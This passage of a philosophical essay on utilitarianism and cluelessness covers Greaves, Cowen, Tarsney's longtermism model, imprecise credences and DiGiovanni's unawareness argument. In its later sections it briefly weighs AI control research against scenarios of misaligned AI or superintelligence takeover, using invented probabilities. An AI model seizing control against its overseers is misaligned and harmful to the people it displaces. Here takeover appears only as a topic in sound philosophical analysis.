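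Railton imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity horribly to the extent that people don't follow a Kantian morality. He accepts that consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase their own theory from human memory. But this wouldn't show that the theory was false. A theory can be true even if believing it does harm, and the reason for giving up consequentialism in this example is that doing so would have better consequences.

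Some philosophers reply that morality is different, because people must be able to recognise a true moral theory and teach it openly. Eggleston thinks utilitarians who deny that their theory is a way of making decisions seem to concede that it can't be the whole of a society's public morality. Sidgwick had already accepted that it might be best for most people not to believe in utilitarianism. Railton objects that a publicity requirement begs the question, because it exempts teaching a moral theory from being judged by its consequences. This defence is fair but will not persuade someone who thinks the purpose of morality is to let people justify their conduct to one another.

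Outside the demon's world, the theory has some practical use. Mill uses it to settle conflicts between rules, and Hare uses it to choose which principles to teach. Juan doesn't calculate before visiting Linda, but he would try to live differently if he stopped believing that a life like his was morally defensible. All of this takes foresight, and choosing principles for a whole society takes more of it than most private decisions do. Utilitarians can therefore show that the theory has a practical use only by giving someone the task of judging long-run effects.

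### If calculation were cheap

Many reasons for following rules are facts about human beings. An agent that could do Ruth's calculation in a thousandth of a second wouldn't lose an hour over each promise, and it could calculate in an emergency and still act in time. The loss from calculating would fall to almost nothing, so an impartial agent would lose about 100 units, fewer than with either rule in the table. It would still have to stop deliberating somewhere, but a few extra levels would take it very little time.

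With c close to zero, calculation is better than the rule whenever e is less than p, but speed doesn't ensure that e is less than p. A fast agent with Ruth's bias would still lose 270 units, more than it would lose by keeping every promise. Thorstad also cites research on "less-is-more" effects, in which simple decision rules reliably do better than complex ones. This can happen because a complex method fits chance features of past cases along with the real patterns, and so predicts new cases badly even if it does more calculation on the same evidence.

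Other people would still need to rely on an agent that could calculate quickly. A friend waiting at the station wants to know that someone will come, and may be unable to predict what the agent will calculate. The agent could count the friend's uncertainty among the consequences, and might conclude that it should commit itself to keeping its promises, even though it could easily calculate each case.

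For Ruth, e and p measured mistakes about consequences that someone could in principle foresee. If they instead measure mistakes about total consequences for all time, both are close to one half, and doing the same calculation faster does not reduce either.

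## The view that unforeseeable effects can be left out

An agent who chooses by the effects she can foresee has to assume that the ones she can't foresee don't favour one act over another. Utilitarians have defended this assumption in two ways. Some say an act's effects fade, so little of importance remains beyond the period she can foresee. Others accept that the effects may last as long as history does, but say they give her no reason to prefer one act over another, because each unforeseen good that might follow is matched by an equally likely unforeseen harm.

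### Ripples on a pond

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart took the first view in *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1973). In a passage that Greaves quotes, he wrote that we don't normally need to consider very remote consequences, because they rapidly approach zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond".

Smart knew that the image doesn't always fit. If Adam and Eve are deciding whether to have children, the effects of their choice don't shrink over time, because there will be no later generations if they decide not to. They can still choose without knowing the details, as long as they have reason to think each generation will be more happy than unhappy. Smart thought an ordinary couple doesn't need to look so far ahead, because ecological limits will determine how many people the world holds. If the couple has no remote descendants, other people will have more, and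 there is no reason to expect one family's descendants to be happier than another's.

But this last step doesn't show that the effects fade. The couple's descendants would replace more and more people in each generation, which is why Greaves rejects Smart's image. Smart can still say that the couple have no idea which group would be happier, but then he is relying on the second defence.

### Adding up a million unknown effects

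Good and bad surprises need not cancel out, even when they are equally likely. Suppose the choice between acts A and B makes a million unforeseeable differences to the future, each independent and equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to A compared with B. The expected sum is 0, but the actual sum is very unlikely to be close to 0. Each difference has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum has a variance of 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of √1,000,000 = 1,000.

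Mathematicians call this kind of running total a random walk. Someone who keeps stepping left or right at random retraces many of her steps, but her typical distance from her starting point still grows with the square root of the number of steps.

Now suppose that A also has a foreseeable advantage of 10. Because the expected sum of the hidden effects is 0, A's expected value is 10 higher than B's. B will still turn out better if the hidden effects add up to less than −10, which is only a hundredth of a standard deviation below the average, so A has about a 50.4% chance of being the better act. The chance that the hidden effects add up to between −10 and 10 is less than 1%. With 100 million hidden effects, A's chance of being better falls to 50.04%, but its expected advantage is still 10.

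Greaves uses the theory of random walks to reject what she calls the cancellation postulate, the claim that unforeseeable effects will very probably almost cancel out. Dorsey found this claim plausible, although he knew of no evidence for it. Greaves replies that causing even one different child to be born will almost certainly matter more than helping an old lady across the road, and that the effects are even less likely to almost cancel out when more children are replaced.

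However, she argues that unforeseeable effects can cancel out in expected value. We can tell a story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, and an exactly matching story in which walking past her does. We have no reason to think either story more likely. If the agent gives both stories in every such pair the same probability, the unforeseeable effects add exactly zero to the difference in expected value, so only the foreseeable effects determine which act the agent should choose.

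In simple cluelessness, the unknown effects give no more reason to favour one act than the other. Greaves concludes that this is no problem for utilitarians who judge acts by expected value, even though those who judge by actual consequences can hardly ever be confident that they have chosen the better act.

Greaves's argument still requires the agent to consider some distant or improbable effects. She counts an effect as foreseeable whenever there is clear overall reason to think that one act makes it more likely than another would, even if it is extremely unlikely either way. For example, a politician whose decision would slightly raise the risk of nuclear war has to include that risk in the calculation.

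### The principle of indifference

Having no reason to think one story more likely than another is not obviously the same as having reason to think them equally likely. To infer that they are equally likely, Greaves needs some version of the principle of indifference, which says that we should give the same probability to possibilities that our evidence supports equally. Lenman rejects this principle, and so do many philosophers of probability.

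Their main objection is that the principle's answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Greaves gives the example of someone taking a book from a shelf who knows only that each cover is a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. If the possibilities are red and nine other colours, it gives red 1/10, and neither division is especially natural.

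The problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose you know only that a square's sides are between 0 and 2 metres long. If you treat all lengths as equally likely, there is a 1/2 chance that the sides are shorter than 1 metre. But the area is between 0 and 4 square metres, and if you treat all areas as equally likely, there is a 1/4 chance that it is less than 1 square metre. The two answers can't both be right, because a square has sides shorter than 1 metre exactly when its area is less than 1 square metre.

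Greaves replies that such paradoxes refute only an unrestricted principle. If you know nothing about a coin except that someone is about to toss it, you should surely give heads a probability of 1/2, even though the coin may be biased. She adds that researchers who use a medical trial to judge how likely a treatment is to work need starting probabilities, and usually choose ones that favour no particular answer. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about what a test result means.

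She admits that nobody has worked out exactly which restricted version is true. But the case of the old lady, unlike those of the book and the square, has an obvious way to pair up the possibilities, because swapping the two acts turns one story about the dictator into the other.

Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is less optimistic about justifying the principle. She agrees with Lenman that we can't predict long-term consequences, and thinks we can't defend the principle independently. But she argues that all practical reasoning relies on it, so giving it up would mean abandoning all of rationality along with consequentialism. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only utilitarians have a problem. Someone choosing a career for her own benefit also has to disregard countless ways either job might lead to disaster. But showing that we need a principle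 doesn't show that it is true, and a utilitarian relies on it for far more than the person choosing a career, whose interest in the consequences mostly ends with her own life.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, challenges Greaves differently, arguing that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. The distinction is certainly hard to apply. Someone who sees the helper stop may become slightly more considerate, and considerate people may bring up their children differently. Once the agent thinks of a connection like this, swapping the acts no longer produces an equally plausible story, and she has to judge how much the connection matters.

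### Why a 50.4% chance can be enough

Frank Jackson, who devised the case of Dr Jill, defends choosing acts by their expected value in *Decision-theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991). Choosing act A on this basis may seem strange when its chance of being better is barely more than one half. But Jackson argues that a moral theory has to guide the agent from her own point of view, and the fact that an act would have the best results can't guide her if she doesn't know it. The probability of having the best results is no better as a guide, since Dr Jill should prescribe the safe drug with the side effects even though it has no chance of being the best one for her patient.

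Suppose that, because of hidden effects, an act has a 60% chance of doing 1 unit more good than the alternative and a 40% chance of doing 1,000 units less. It is probably the better act, but no sensible person would choose it. The 50.4% therefore doesn't measure how strong a reason the agent has to choose A. Her reason is the 10 units, which would be worth just as much if there were no hidden effects.

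Jackson also uses expected value to explain why a utilitarian would often concentrate on the people near her. He imagines a squad controlling the crowd at a football match. Each member could roam the whole ground, helping wherever possible, or take responsibility for one section. The second plan usually works better, because the members get to know their own sections and don't get in one another's way. Similarly, an agent who cares about everyone equally may do more good by giving most of her attention to people she understands than by trying to help everybody.

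Burch-Brown's argument about patterns of action gives another reason not to worry about the 50.4%. If 10,000 people face the same choice and all choose A, the foreseeable advantages add up to 100,000. If their hidden effects are independent, the total of those effects typically differs from zero by 1,000 × √10,000, or 100,000. Together, their choices then have about an 84% chance of doing more good than if they had all chosen B. For a million people, the total foreseeable advantage is ten times the typical total of the hidden effects, so choosing A is practically certain to do more good.

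But these calculations assume that the hidden effects average zero. If each choice of A also did 20 units of unnoticed harm on average, a million people choosing it would almost certainly make things worse. Random differences matter less over many choices, but an agent still needs evidence, or the principle of indifference, to rule out a hidden effect that is consistently good or consistently bad.

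### Beaches and bombs

Cowen (2006) argues in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* that we have good reason to pursue large benefits even under radical uncertainty. His first example is a terrorist about to detonate a nuclear bomb in Manhattan. Stopping the terrorist would save millions of people and change who is born later, perhaps producing another Hitler. Nobody would hesitate because of that possibility, and Cowen thinks the consequences alone justify stopping the attack.

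Cowen offers an argument that seems to avoid estimating the long run. An asteroid might end human history soon, in which case only the immediate deaths from the attack would matter. He says that if the more distant future is truly impossible to estimate, the possibility of a short future should decide the question. But a long future is important even if we can't say whether the attack would improve it. The possibility of a short future is decisive only if the agent treats the effects on a long one as neutral, an assumption Lenman disputes.

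Lenman gives a second example. The Allies have to choose between two French beaches for the invasion that will decide the war against Hitler. One beach is probably much better than the other, but they have no idea which. The only difference they know of is that a dog will break its leg if they land at beach A. By expected value, they should choose beach B to spare the dog, since everything else balances. Lenman thinks the dog's injury is at best an extremely weak reason to choose B.

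Cowen traces Lenman's intuition to what he calls the Principle of Roughness. When two options differ in complex ways and seem roughly equal, a small improvement to one needn't make it the better option. If we think Beethoven and Mozart are about equally great, finding another short piano piece by Beethoven won't change our minds, but finding fifty more symphonies as good as his Fifth probably would. Cowen then replaces the dog with a hundred civilians, who will die if the Allies land at beach A. The outcome of the war is as uncertain as before, but now it seems obvious that the Allies should choose beach B. He concludes that uncertainty makes small benefits less important and large ones relatively more important, a view he calls "big event consequentialism".

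Cowen's defence is more limited than Greaves's. If the unknown effects balance exactly, the dog's leg settles the choice just as the hundred lives do. Cowen's view may describe our intuitions better, but most of the good that people do consists of small benefits. If uncertainty makes those benefits less important, the man in the rain has less reason to help the old lady than he thinks. Cowen accepts that many small benefits can add up to a large one, but says this doesn't help in a one-off choice.

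In another of Cowen's examples, the Allies' only reason to favour either beach is that beach A would be better in a windstorm, which is very unlikely at that time of year. Cowen thinks that they should choose beach A, and that in real life we nearly always know at least this much about the major consequences of our choices. Lenman's objection is strongest in the special case where we know nothing at all.

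This example answers Lenman, but it also makes unforeseen effects harder to leave out. Suppose one effect of act A is equally likely to be worth +1,000 or −1,000. A clue that raises the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 51% raises A's expected value by 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20 units, twice A's foreseeable advantage. An agent who nearly always has some evidence about the major consequences can't assume that they balance exactly, so she has to find out which outcome the evidence favors.

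### How quickly a benefit has to fade

Although an act's actual effects may grow for centuries, the effects an agent can expect might fade. An agent may have good reason to think an act will improve the next ten years, but much less reason to think the improvement will last a thousand years.

Suppose an act produces a benefit worth v a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that something wipes it out for good. A war might destroy a new hospital, for example, or somebody might have built another one there anyway. The benefit has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 years and a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If r is the yearly risk and the benefit grows at a rate g, its total expected value is:

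∫₀^∞ v e^((g − r)t) dt = v / (r − g), if g is less than r

Without growth, the benefit is worth v / 0.01 = 100v, and 99% of that comes in about the first 460 years, so an agent who couldn't see any further ahead would miss very little. If the benefit also grows by 0.5% a year, it is worth 200v. At 0.9% it is worth 1,000v, and half of that comes after nearly 700 years. If growth matches the risk, every future year is worth as much in expectation as the first, and the sum has no limit.

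Smart's ripples therefore depend on the difference between two rates that are hard to estimate and leave much room for disagreement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, assumes a 2% chance each year that the world will change so much that past trends no longer apply. This gives an even chance of such a change within about 35 years. Forecasts from a tournament on existential risk suggested a yearly probability of only 0.05% to 0.7%, but they covered only catastrophes and extremely rapid economic growth. With a middle value of 0.2%, an even chance takes about 350 years. A benefit that doesn't grow would be worth 50v at the 2% rate and 500v at the 0.2% rate.

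### Tarsney's two gifts

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines whether this kind of fading defeats longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our acts might affect the far future. He compares two ways of giving away $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries will save about 333 lives. At 30 years each, that is about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in good health.

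The donor could instead spend the money on preventing human extinction. Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the probability of humanity surviving that period by one percentage point. The money buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours of work that humanity has available, and would therefore raise that probability by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney thinks this estimate is much too pessimistic, but he wants to test longtermism under unfavourable assumptions. He also counts only benefits that come after the thousand years.

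From then on, the benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the donor helped to save, or another civilisation might arise that would have replaced ours if we had died out. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at a rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt), so r works like the yearly risk to the hospital.

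Suppose people stay on Earth and produce 6 billion QALYs a year. The donation is then worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ = 0.00012 QALYs a year in expectation, and its total value is about 0.00012 / r. To beat the 10,000 QALYs from public health, r has to be below 0.000000012, or about one nullifying event every 80 million years. Even with no nullifying events, the total would be only about 60,000 QALYs, because Tarsney assumes Earth remains habitable for 500 million years.

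In his other model, people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million of them. Converted into QALYs, Tarsney's results are:

| Average time between nullifying events | Value of preventing extinction if people stay on Earth | Value if they settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.012 QALYs | 0.012 QALYs |
| 1,000 years | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 years | 1.2 | 33,000 |
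| 100,000 years | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 million years | 120 | 470 billion |

If people settle other stars, preventing extinction does more good than public health as long as r is below about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, so its annual growth rate is 3/t, which falls from 3% in year 100 to 0.03% in year 10,000. Any fixed risk eventually exceeds this rate, so the total expected benefit is finite. But if nullifying events are 10,000 years apart on average, the risk doesn't exceed the growth rate until year 30,000, and the expected benefit grows enormously before then.

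Nobody knows what r is, and Tarsney argues that using a single best guess is a mistake. Suppose a donor is 99% sure that nullifying events come every 100 years, but thinks there is a 1% chance they come every million years. If people settle other stars, her donation is worth about 4.7 billion QALYs in expectation, almost all of it from the possibility she considers unlikely. Uncertainty about how quickly benefits fade therefore makes the far future more important. The case for longtermism may then depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits, and Tarsney acknowledges that many people think it fanatical to base decisions on them.

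His model applies to acts that aim at a lasting change. The man who helps an old lady across the road can't name a lasting state of the world that he is making more likely, and this is true of most of what people do. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that the long-term effects of our options outweigh the short-term ones in fewer decisions than longtermists suppose. Harris summarises Thorstad's three reasons in a guide to the paper. An act's effects may not persist, which Thorstad calls rapid diminution. They may persist in ways we can't predict, so that the possible benefits and harms cancel out. And even if there is an act with excellent long-term effects, we may not have thought of it. Thorstad accepts some exceptions, such as searching for large asteroids that might hit Earth.

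The first two reasons correspond to the two defences of leaving out distant effects, and an agent can rely on both. She might think that 90% of an act's expected benefits will disappear within a century and have no idea whether the rest of its effects will be good or bad.

But some changes may not fade even in expectation. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values get better or worse at random, one step at a time. If somebody improves them by one step today, then at every later time they will be, in expectation, one step better than they would otherwise have been. The improvement would fade if something tended to pull values back to a normal level. It is hard to tell which is closer to the truth without looking at how long past changes have lasted.

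### Evidence from history

Economists have found apparent effects of events from centuries ago. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government forced communities in parts of what are now Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Melissa Dell, in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), compared districts on either side of the boundary of the forced-labour area. She estimated that households in districts that had sent workers now consume about 25% less, and that more of their children have stunted growth. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn reported an even older influence in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), finding that people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs, which favoured male labour, have less equal views about the roles of men and women.

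Morgan Kelly questioned the statistics behind many such findings in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places resemble each other in traits such as climate, wealth and religion, so a hundred regions provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. If a historical map and a modern map both have large patches of high and low values, the patches may overlap by chance, and the overlap can look like a strong relationship in standard tests. Kelly took 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable with random patterns in which nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, these patterns often explained the modern data better than the real history did.

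Another problem is that economists naturally study events that might have left a mark, such as colonial labour systems, and pay less attention to the many local laws and quarrels that left none. Even if every published finding were correct, we could infer only that some acts have effects that last for centuries, not that a typical act does. This is still enough to cast doubt on Smart's ripples as a general rule.

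An effect can also persist without being predictable. The first farmers to use ploughs could not have known that they might influence opinions about working women thousands of years later. Tarsney distinguishes having the power to improve the far future from knowing how to do it. He thinks that someone who knew the exact chance of every possible result of every act would almost certainly have that power, even with an ordinary person's physical abilities. She could write a book of instructions for the people and institutions with the most influence over the future, with enough new scientific discoveries and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it.

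## The view that even expected value cannot be compared

Nobody knows the exact chance of every possible result of an act. Utilitarians who choose by expected value usually say an agent can rely on her best estimates instead. Some philosophers now doubt that she has a single best estimate of an act's effects on the distant future. If she doesn't, she may be unable to say which of two acts has the higher expected value.

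### Reasons on both sides

Greaves applies the principle of indifference to the old lady and the dictator, but she doesn't think it works for many gifts to charity. One of her examples is paying for bed nets that protect children from malaria. The nets save lives, which can affect the size of the population for generations. Unlike the timing of a conception, this effect is systematic, and researchers have some evidence about it.

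The evidence is mixed on whether the population would grow because more children survive, or shrink because parents who expect their children to survive choose to have fewer. It is also unclear whether a larger or smaller population would be better. More people would put more strain on the natural world, but they might also produce more inventions.

The donor's position therefore meets Greaves's three conditions for complex cluelessness. She has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of donating would tend to be substantially better than those of keeping the money, and other reasons to think they would tend to be substantially worse. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Swapping the two acts doesn't show that the reasons cancel out, because it doesn't turn a study of family size into an equally strong argument about inventions.

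Greaves observes that everyday decisions often have this structure too, and that few people find it deeply troubling. She suggests that donors' unease may have another source. But someone choosing between two cities to live in can learn a lot from people who have lived in each, while no one can tell a donor how a donation affected the rest of history.

### Sets of probabilities

Someone has an imprecise credence when representing her beliefs takes a set of probability functions instead of a single one. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) discusses an example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red ball is 1/3, but the probability of drawing a black one could be anything from 0 to 2/3. An agent with an imprecise credence keeps this whole range rather than settling on one number within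 it.

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of black fits both preferences, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3. Defenders of imprecise credences can say that these people are reasonably avoiding bets whose odds they don't know.

An agent with a set of probability functions has a set of expected values for each act, so she needs a new rule for choosing. Under the maximality rule, she may not do act a if there is a single alternative b such that

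EV_P(b) > EV_P(a) for every probability function P in her set

Otherwise, she may do a. If a does better on some functions and b does better on others, she may choose either.

The maximality rule can allow an act that isn't best on any function in her set. Suppose the set contains two functions. Act a is worth 100 on one and 0 on the other, b is worth 0 and 100, and c is worth 40 on both. No act beats another on both functions, so the rule allows all three. A stricter "liberal" rule allows only acts that are best on at least one function, which excludes c. A cautious rule known as Γ-maxmin ("gamma-maxmin") selects c, because its lowest expected value is 40, while the lowest for a and b is 0. Mogensen finds the cautious rule far too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality. He considers maximality too plausible to dismiss, though he doesn't claim it is the correct rule.

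### A sure gain that settles nothing

Suppose an act brings a sure short-run gain of 10 units of welfare. It also has long-run effects whose expected value, compared with refraining, lies anywhere between −1,000 and +1,200, depending on the probability function. Adding the short-run gain gives the act's total advantage over refraining:

| Sure gain | On the least favourable function | On a function where the long-run effects balance | On the most favourable function |
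|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −990 | +10 | +1,210 |
| 20 | −980 | +20 | +1,220 |

With a gain of 10, acting is better on some functions and refraining is better on others, so the maximality rule allows both. It still allows both with a gain of 20, and requires the agent to act only if the gain is more than 1,000.

If the agent had only one probability function, the extra 10 units could change what she should do. For example, if she put the expected value of the long-run effects at −15, she should refrain when the gain is 10 and act when it is 20. Philosophers call preferences "insensitive to mild sweetening" when such small improvements leave them unsettled, as in Cowen's comparison of Beethoven and Mozart.

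In simple cluelessness, by contrast, the hidden effects add exactly zero to the difference in expected value, so a gain of even 1 unit determines which act has the higher expected value.

The philosopher Adam Elga objects that imprecise credences can lead an agent to pass up a guaranteed benefit. His example uses bets, but the same argument applies to lives. Suppose an agent's probability for some claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. She can do one act that saves 15 lives if the claim is false and loses 10 if it is true, and then another that saves 15 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false. Doing both would certainly save 5 lives. But the expected value of the first act ranges from −5 to +12.5, and that of the second from −7.5 to +10. If she judges each act separately, she may refuse both.

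Mogensen replies that anyone who wants to call her irrational can deny that a series of individually rational choices is always rational as a whole. If she treats the two acts as one plan, doing both beats doing neither by 5 lives on every function. Planning this way works if she knows that both opportunities are coming, but the need for it shows that she can't safely apply the maximality rule to one act at a time.

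### Bed nets and Batkid

In 2013, the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children, arranged for Miles Scott, a boy who had recently completed treatment for leukaemia, to spend a day in San Francisco playing Batman's sidekick, Batkid. The event cost the city about $105,000, which two donors covered. Mogensen cites a 2018 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, saves a young child's life for roughly $4,500, so the same money could have saved about 23 children.

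Peter Singer, a utilitarian, used this story to argue that donors should save lives instead of granting wishes. Mogensen replies that saving a life is better than granting a wish only if everything else is equal. Some of the population studies he reviews report a fall in births large enough to offset the lives saved, while others find a smaller fall. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so they are hard to combine. Reducing malaria may also speed up economic growth, though the evidence for this is mixed too.

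All these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a change of one part in 10¹⁶ is worth one life. Suppose a donor can either save one child with bed nets or give the same money to Make-A-Wish. If her set includes a probability function on which the nets add two parts in 10¹⁶ to the risk of extinction, the nets do more harm than good on that function. Our evidence is not precise enough to rule out an effect this small.

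Mogensen concludes that an impartial donor who has imprecise credences and follows the maximality rule need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse. He suspects that the same is true of projects to prevent extinction, because nobody has good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aim.

The liberal rule might at least exclude Make-A-Wish once other charities are available. If bed nets are harmful because they increase the population, family planning is presumably better than granting wishes. If they are harmful for some other reason, another charity may address that problem. Make-A-Wish might then not be the best choice on any function. Mogensen doubts that we can count on this, since many sensible-looking projects have had no effect or made things worse.

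Mogensen's argument depends on the donor's set being wide enough, which he admits he can't prove. One proposal is that an agent's credence should cover every chance her evidence leaves open. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise credences, gives a counterexample. Someone draws a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards heads is matched by one equally biased towards tails. The coin may have any bias, but the right credence in heads is exactly 1/2. So not knowing the chances doesn't always justify a range of credences. Mogensen relies on the intuition that the evidence about bed nets is too messy for a precise estimate. He is still inclined to believe bed nets are the better choice, but he can't find a decision theory that supports this without understating our uncertainty.

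### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Mogensen's donor can at least describe the effects she is unsure about. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds the problem of unawareness, which is that an agent has not conceived of some possible outcomes. Even the outcomes an agent has conceived of are vague. "People settle other stars" covers many possible futures, some wonderful and some terrible.

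DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, replaces expected value with what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value. The agent works it out in four steps:

1. She lists the kinds of future she can think of and adds a "catch-all" for every future that her list leaves out.
2. She divides each kind of future into more specific versions.
3. She gives each version a value. Because she can't say exactly how likely each version is, she uses a set of probability functions.
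4. She calculates the act's expected value on every function. The result is a set of numbers.

For example, she might divide "a superintelligence with bad goals takes over" into a future where it leaves people nothing and another where it leaves them 1% of the resources it controls. Suppose these futures are worth 0 and 10 units. If one function gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the expected value of a takeover is 2 under the first function and 8 under the second.

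As with the maximality rule, one act is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every function. DiGiovanni thinks this hardly ever happens. His main example is research on controlling AI systems that may not share human goals. On one set of estimates, the research reduces the probability that such systems take over and settle space, which makes three other kinds of future more likely. Whether this is an improvement depends on how good a future under benevolent humans would be:

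| Kind of future | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with its own goals is in control | −2.0 percentage points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fairly benevolent humans are in control | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Fairly malevolent humans are in control | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

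DiGiovanni admits that he made up these numbers, but he argues that nobody can justify a much narrower range. He defends valuing a future under benevolent humans at only 0.2, which may seem absurd, on the grounds that we know little about how they would behave over millions of years, or whether they would think more carefully than an AI before fixing their values permanently.

The conclusion depends heavily on how wide the ranges are. Greaves and William MacAskill argue that no reasonable set of probability functions is wide enough to undermine the case for improving the far future. They think a reasonable set would exclude any function on which spending $100 to reduce risks from AI saves 0.001 lives or fewer in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire, for example by making AI companies complacent. Neither side can settle this with data, because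 nobody has observed the effects in question.

A more hopeful suggestion is that outcomes we haven't thought of cancel out, since we have no idea which act they favour. DiGiovanni replies that this symmetry breaks as soon as we discover one of them. Suppose someone campaigning for the welfare of possibly conscious AI systems realises that public sympathy could help dangerous systems gain power. She should probably also revise her view of the risks she still hasn't thought of. But she may have overlooked benefits too, because people tend to notice some kinds of possibility more than others. She may think of too many benefits if she is eager to act, or too many harms if she is afraid of mistakes.

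One reader replied that if we know our estimates are biased, we should correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions, and their net effect is unclear. He thinks this is different from having no evidence, and he has called simple cluelessness "fake".

### The chess player and the grandmaster

In June 2026, DiGiovanni summarised his argument as three premises:

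1. To justify preferring one act to another for the sake of everyone's welfare, an agent needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could weigh up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such grounds. Nor does she have grounds to expect that the two acts would come out equal.
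3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is in fact too coarse.

He concludes that we aren't justified in preferring any act to any other on the basis of its total consequences. He thinks values such as honesty and compassion can still guide us, so he doesn't infer that nothing we do matters. But an act utilitarian can't easily fall back on these values, because on her theory they matter only for their effects on welfare.

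The argument therefore applies even to Cowen's example of the terrorist with a nuclear bomb. If we can't compare the total consequences of stopping the attack and allowing it, an act utilitarian has no moral reason to stop it. Chappell thinks that some acts obviously have better expected consequences than others, and that we should reject any philosophical argument to the contrary. DiGiovanni replies that we can't simply see which act has better total consequences, because that depends on weighing an immense number of possibilities. He can still say that we have other reasons to stop the terrorist, but a strict act utilitarian has to find a mistake in the argument or accept a conclusion at least as hard to believe as Lenman's about Hitler.

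Several entrants in the Cluelessness Critiques Competition, held on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, looked for that mistake in the first premise. One compared the agent to a weak chess player who can barely see two moves ahead. The player doesn't know which move a grandmaster would choose, but she can still have good reasons for her own, such as protecting her king.

The comparison with chess is less helpful than it seems. Protecting the king is a good reason for a move because players have learned from a great many finished games that those who expose their kings tend to lose. The weak player therefore has grounds to expect a grandmaster to approve, even if she has never thought about grandmasters. DiGiovanni likewise allows us to trust our intuitions where we understand how something works and have often succeeded in similar cases. But we have no comparable record of how saving a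 life turns out over the whole of history.

*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another entry, asks what the idealised evaluator is supposed to know. It could have only our evidence but unlimited reasoning power, or it could know every consequence. Even a perfectly informed evaluator might find no common scale for human happiness and the experiences of fish. DiGiovanni, one of the competition's judges, commented that we need only *expect* the evaluator to prefer an act, not know that it would. Before a coin toss, for example, an evaluator who knew enough physics might be certain of heads or certain of tails. Both possibilities seem equally plausible to us, so we should give heads a probability of about one half.

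This evaluator knows more than we do about the coin. But elsewhere DiGiovanni endorses researcher Jesse Clifton's description of an evaluator who has the same evidence as us and reasons far better. The entry is right that these are different standards. DiGiovanni says the evaluator isn't essential, because anyone who cares impartially about all outcomes should try to account for the ones she hasn't thought of, and an act utilitarian can hardly disagree with that.

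Another proposal from the competition would replace the maximality rule with one that compares the midpoints of the ranges. In the earlier example, the act's advantage ranged from −990 to +1,210, with a midpoint of +110, so under this rule the agent should act. If the least favourable long-run value were −1,300 instead of −1,000, the midpoint would be −40 and she should refrain. DiGiovanni objects that the ends of the range are too vague for us to tell which is further from zero. This seems right for ranges as speculative as his, though the rule could help where the evidence clearly limits one side.

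### Starting from particular reasons

Clifton proposed a version of bracketing, which means setting aside the effects about which an agent is clueless and choosing by the rest. An agent considering a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation has a reason to give, because the money is likely to save lives soon. She can't tell whether the remaining effects are good or bad, so on this view they give her no reason to refuse. She can reach this conclusion without assuming that those effects add up to zero or saying which act has the higher total expected value.

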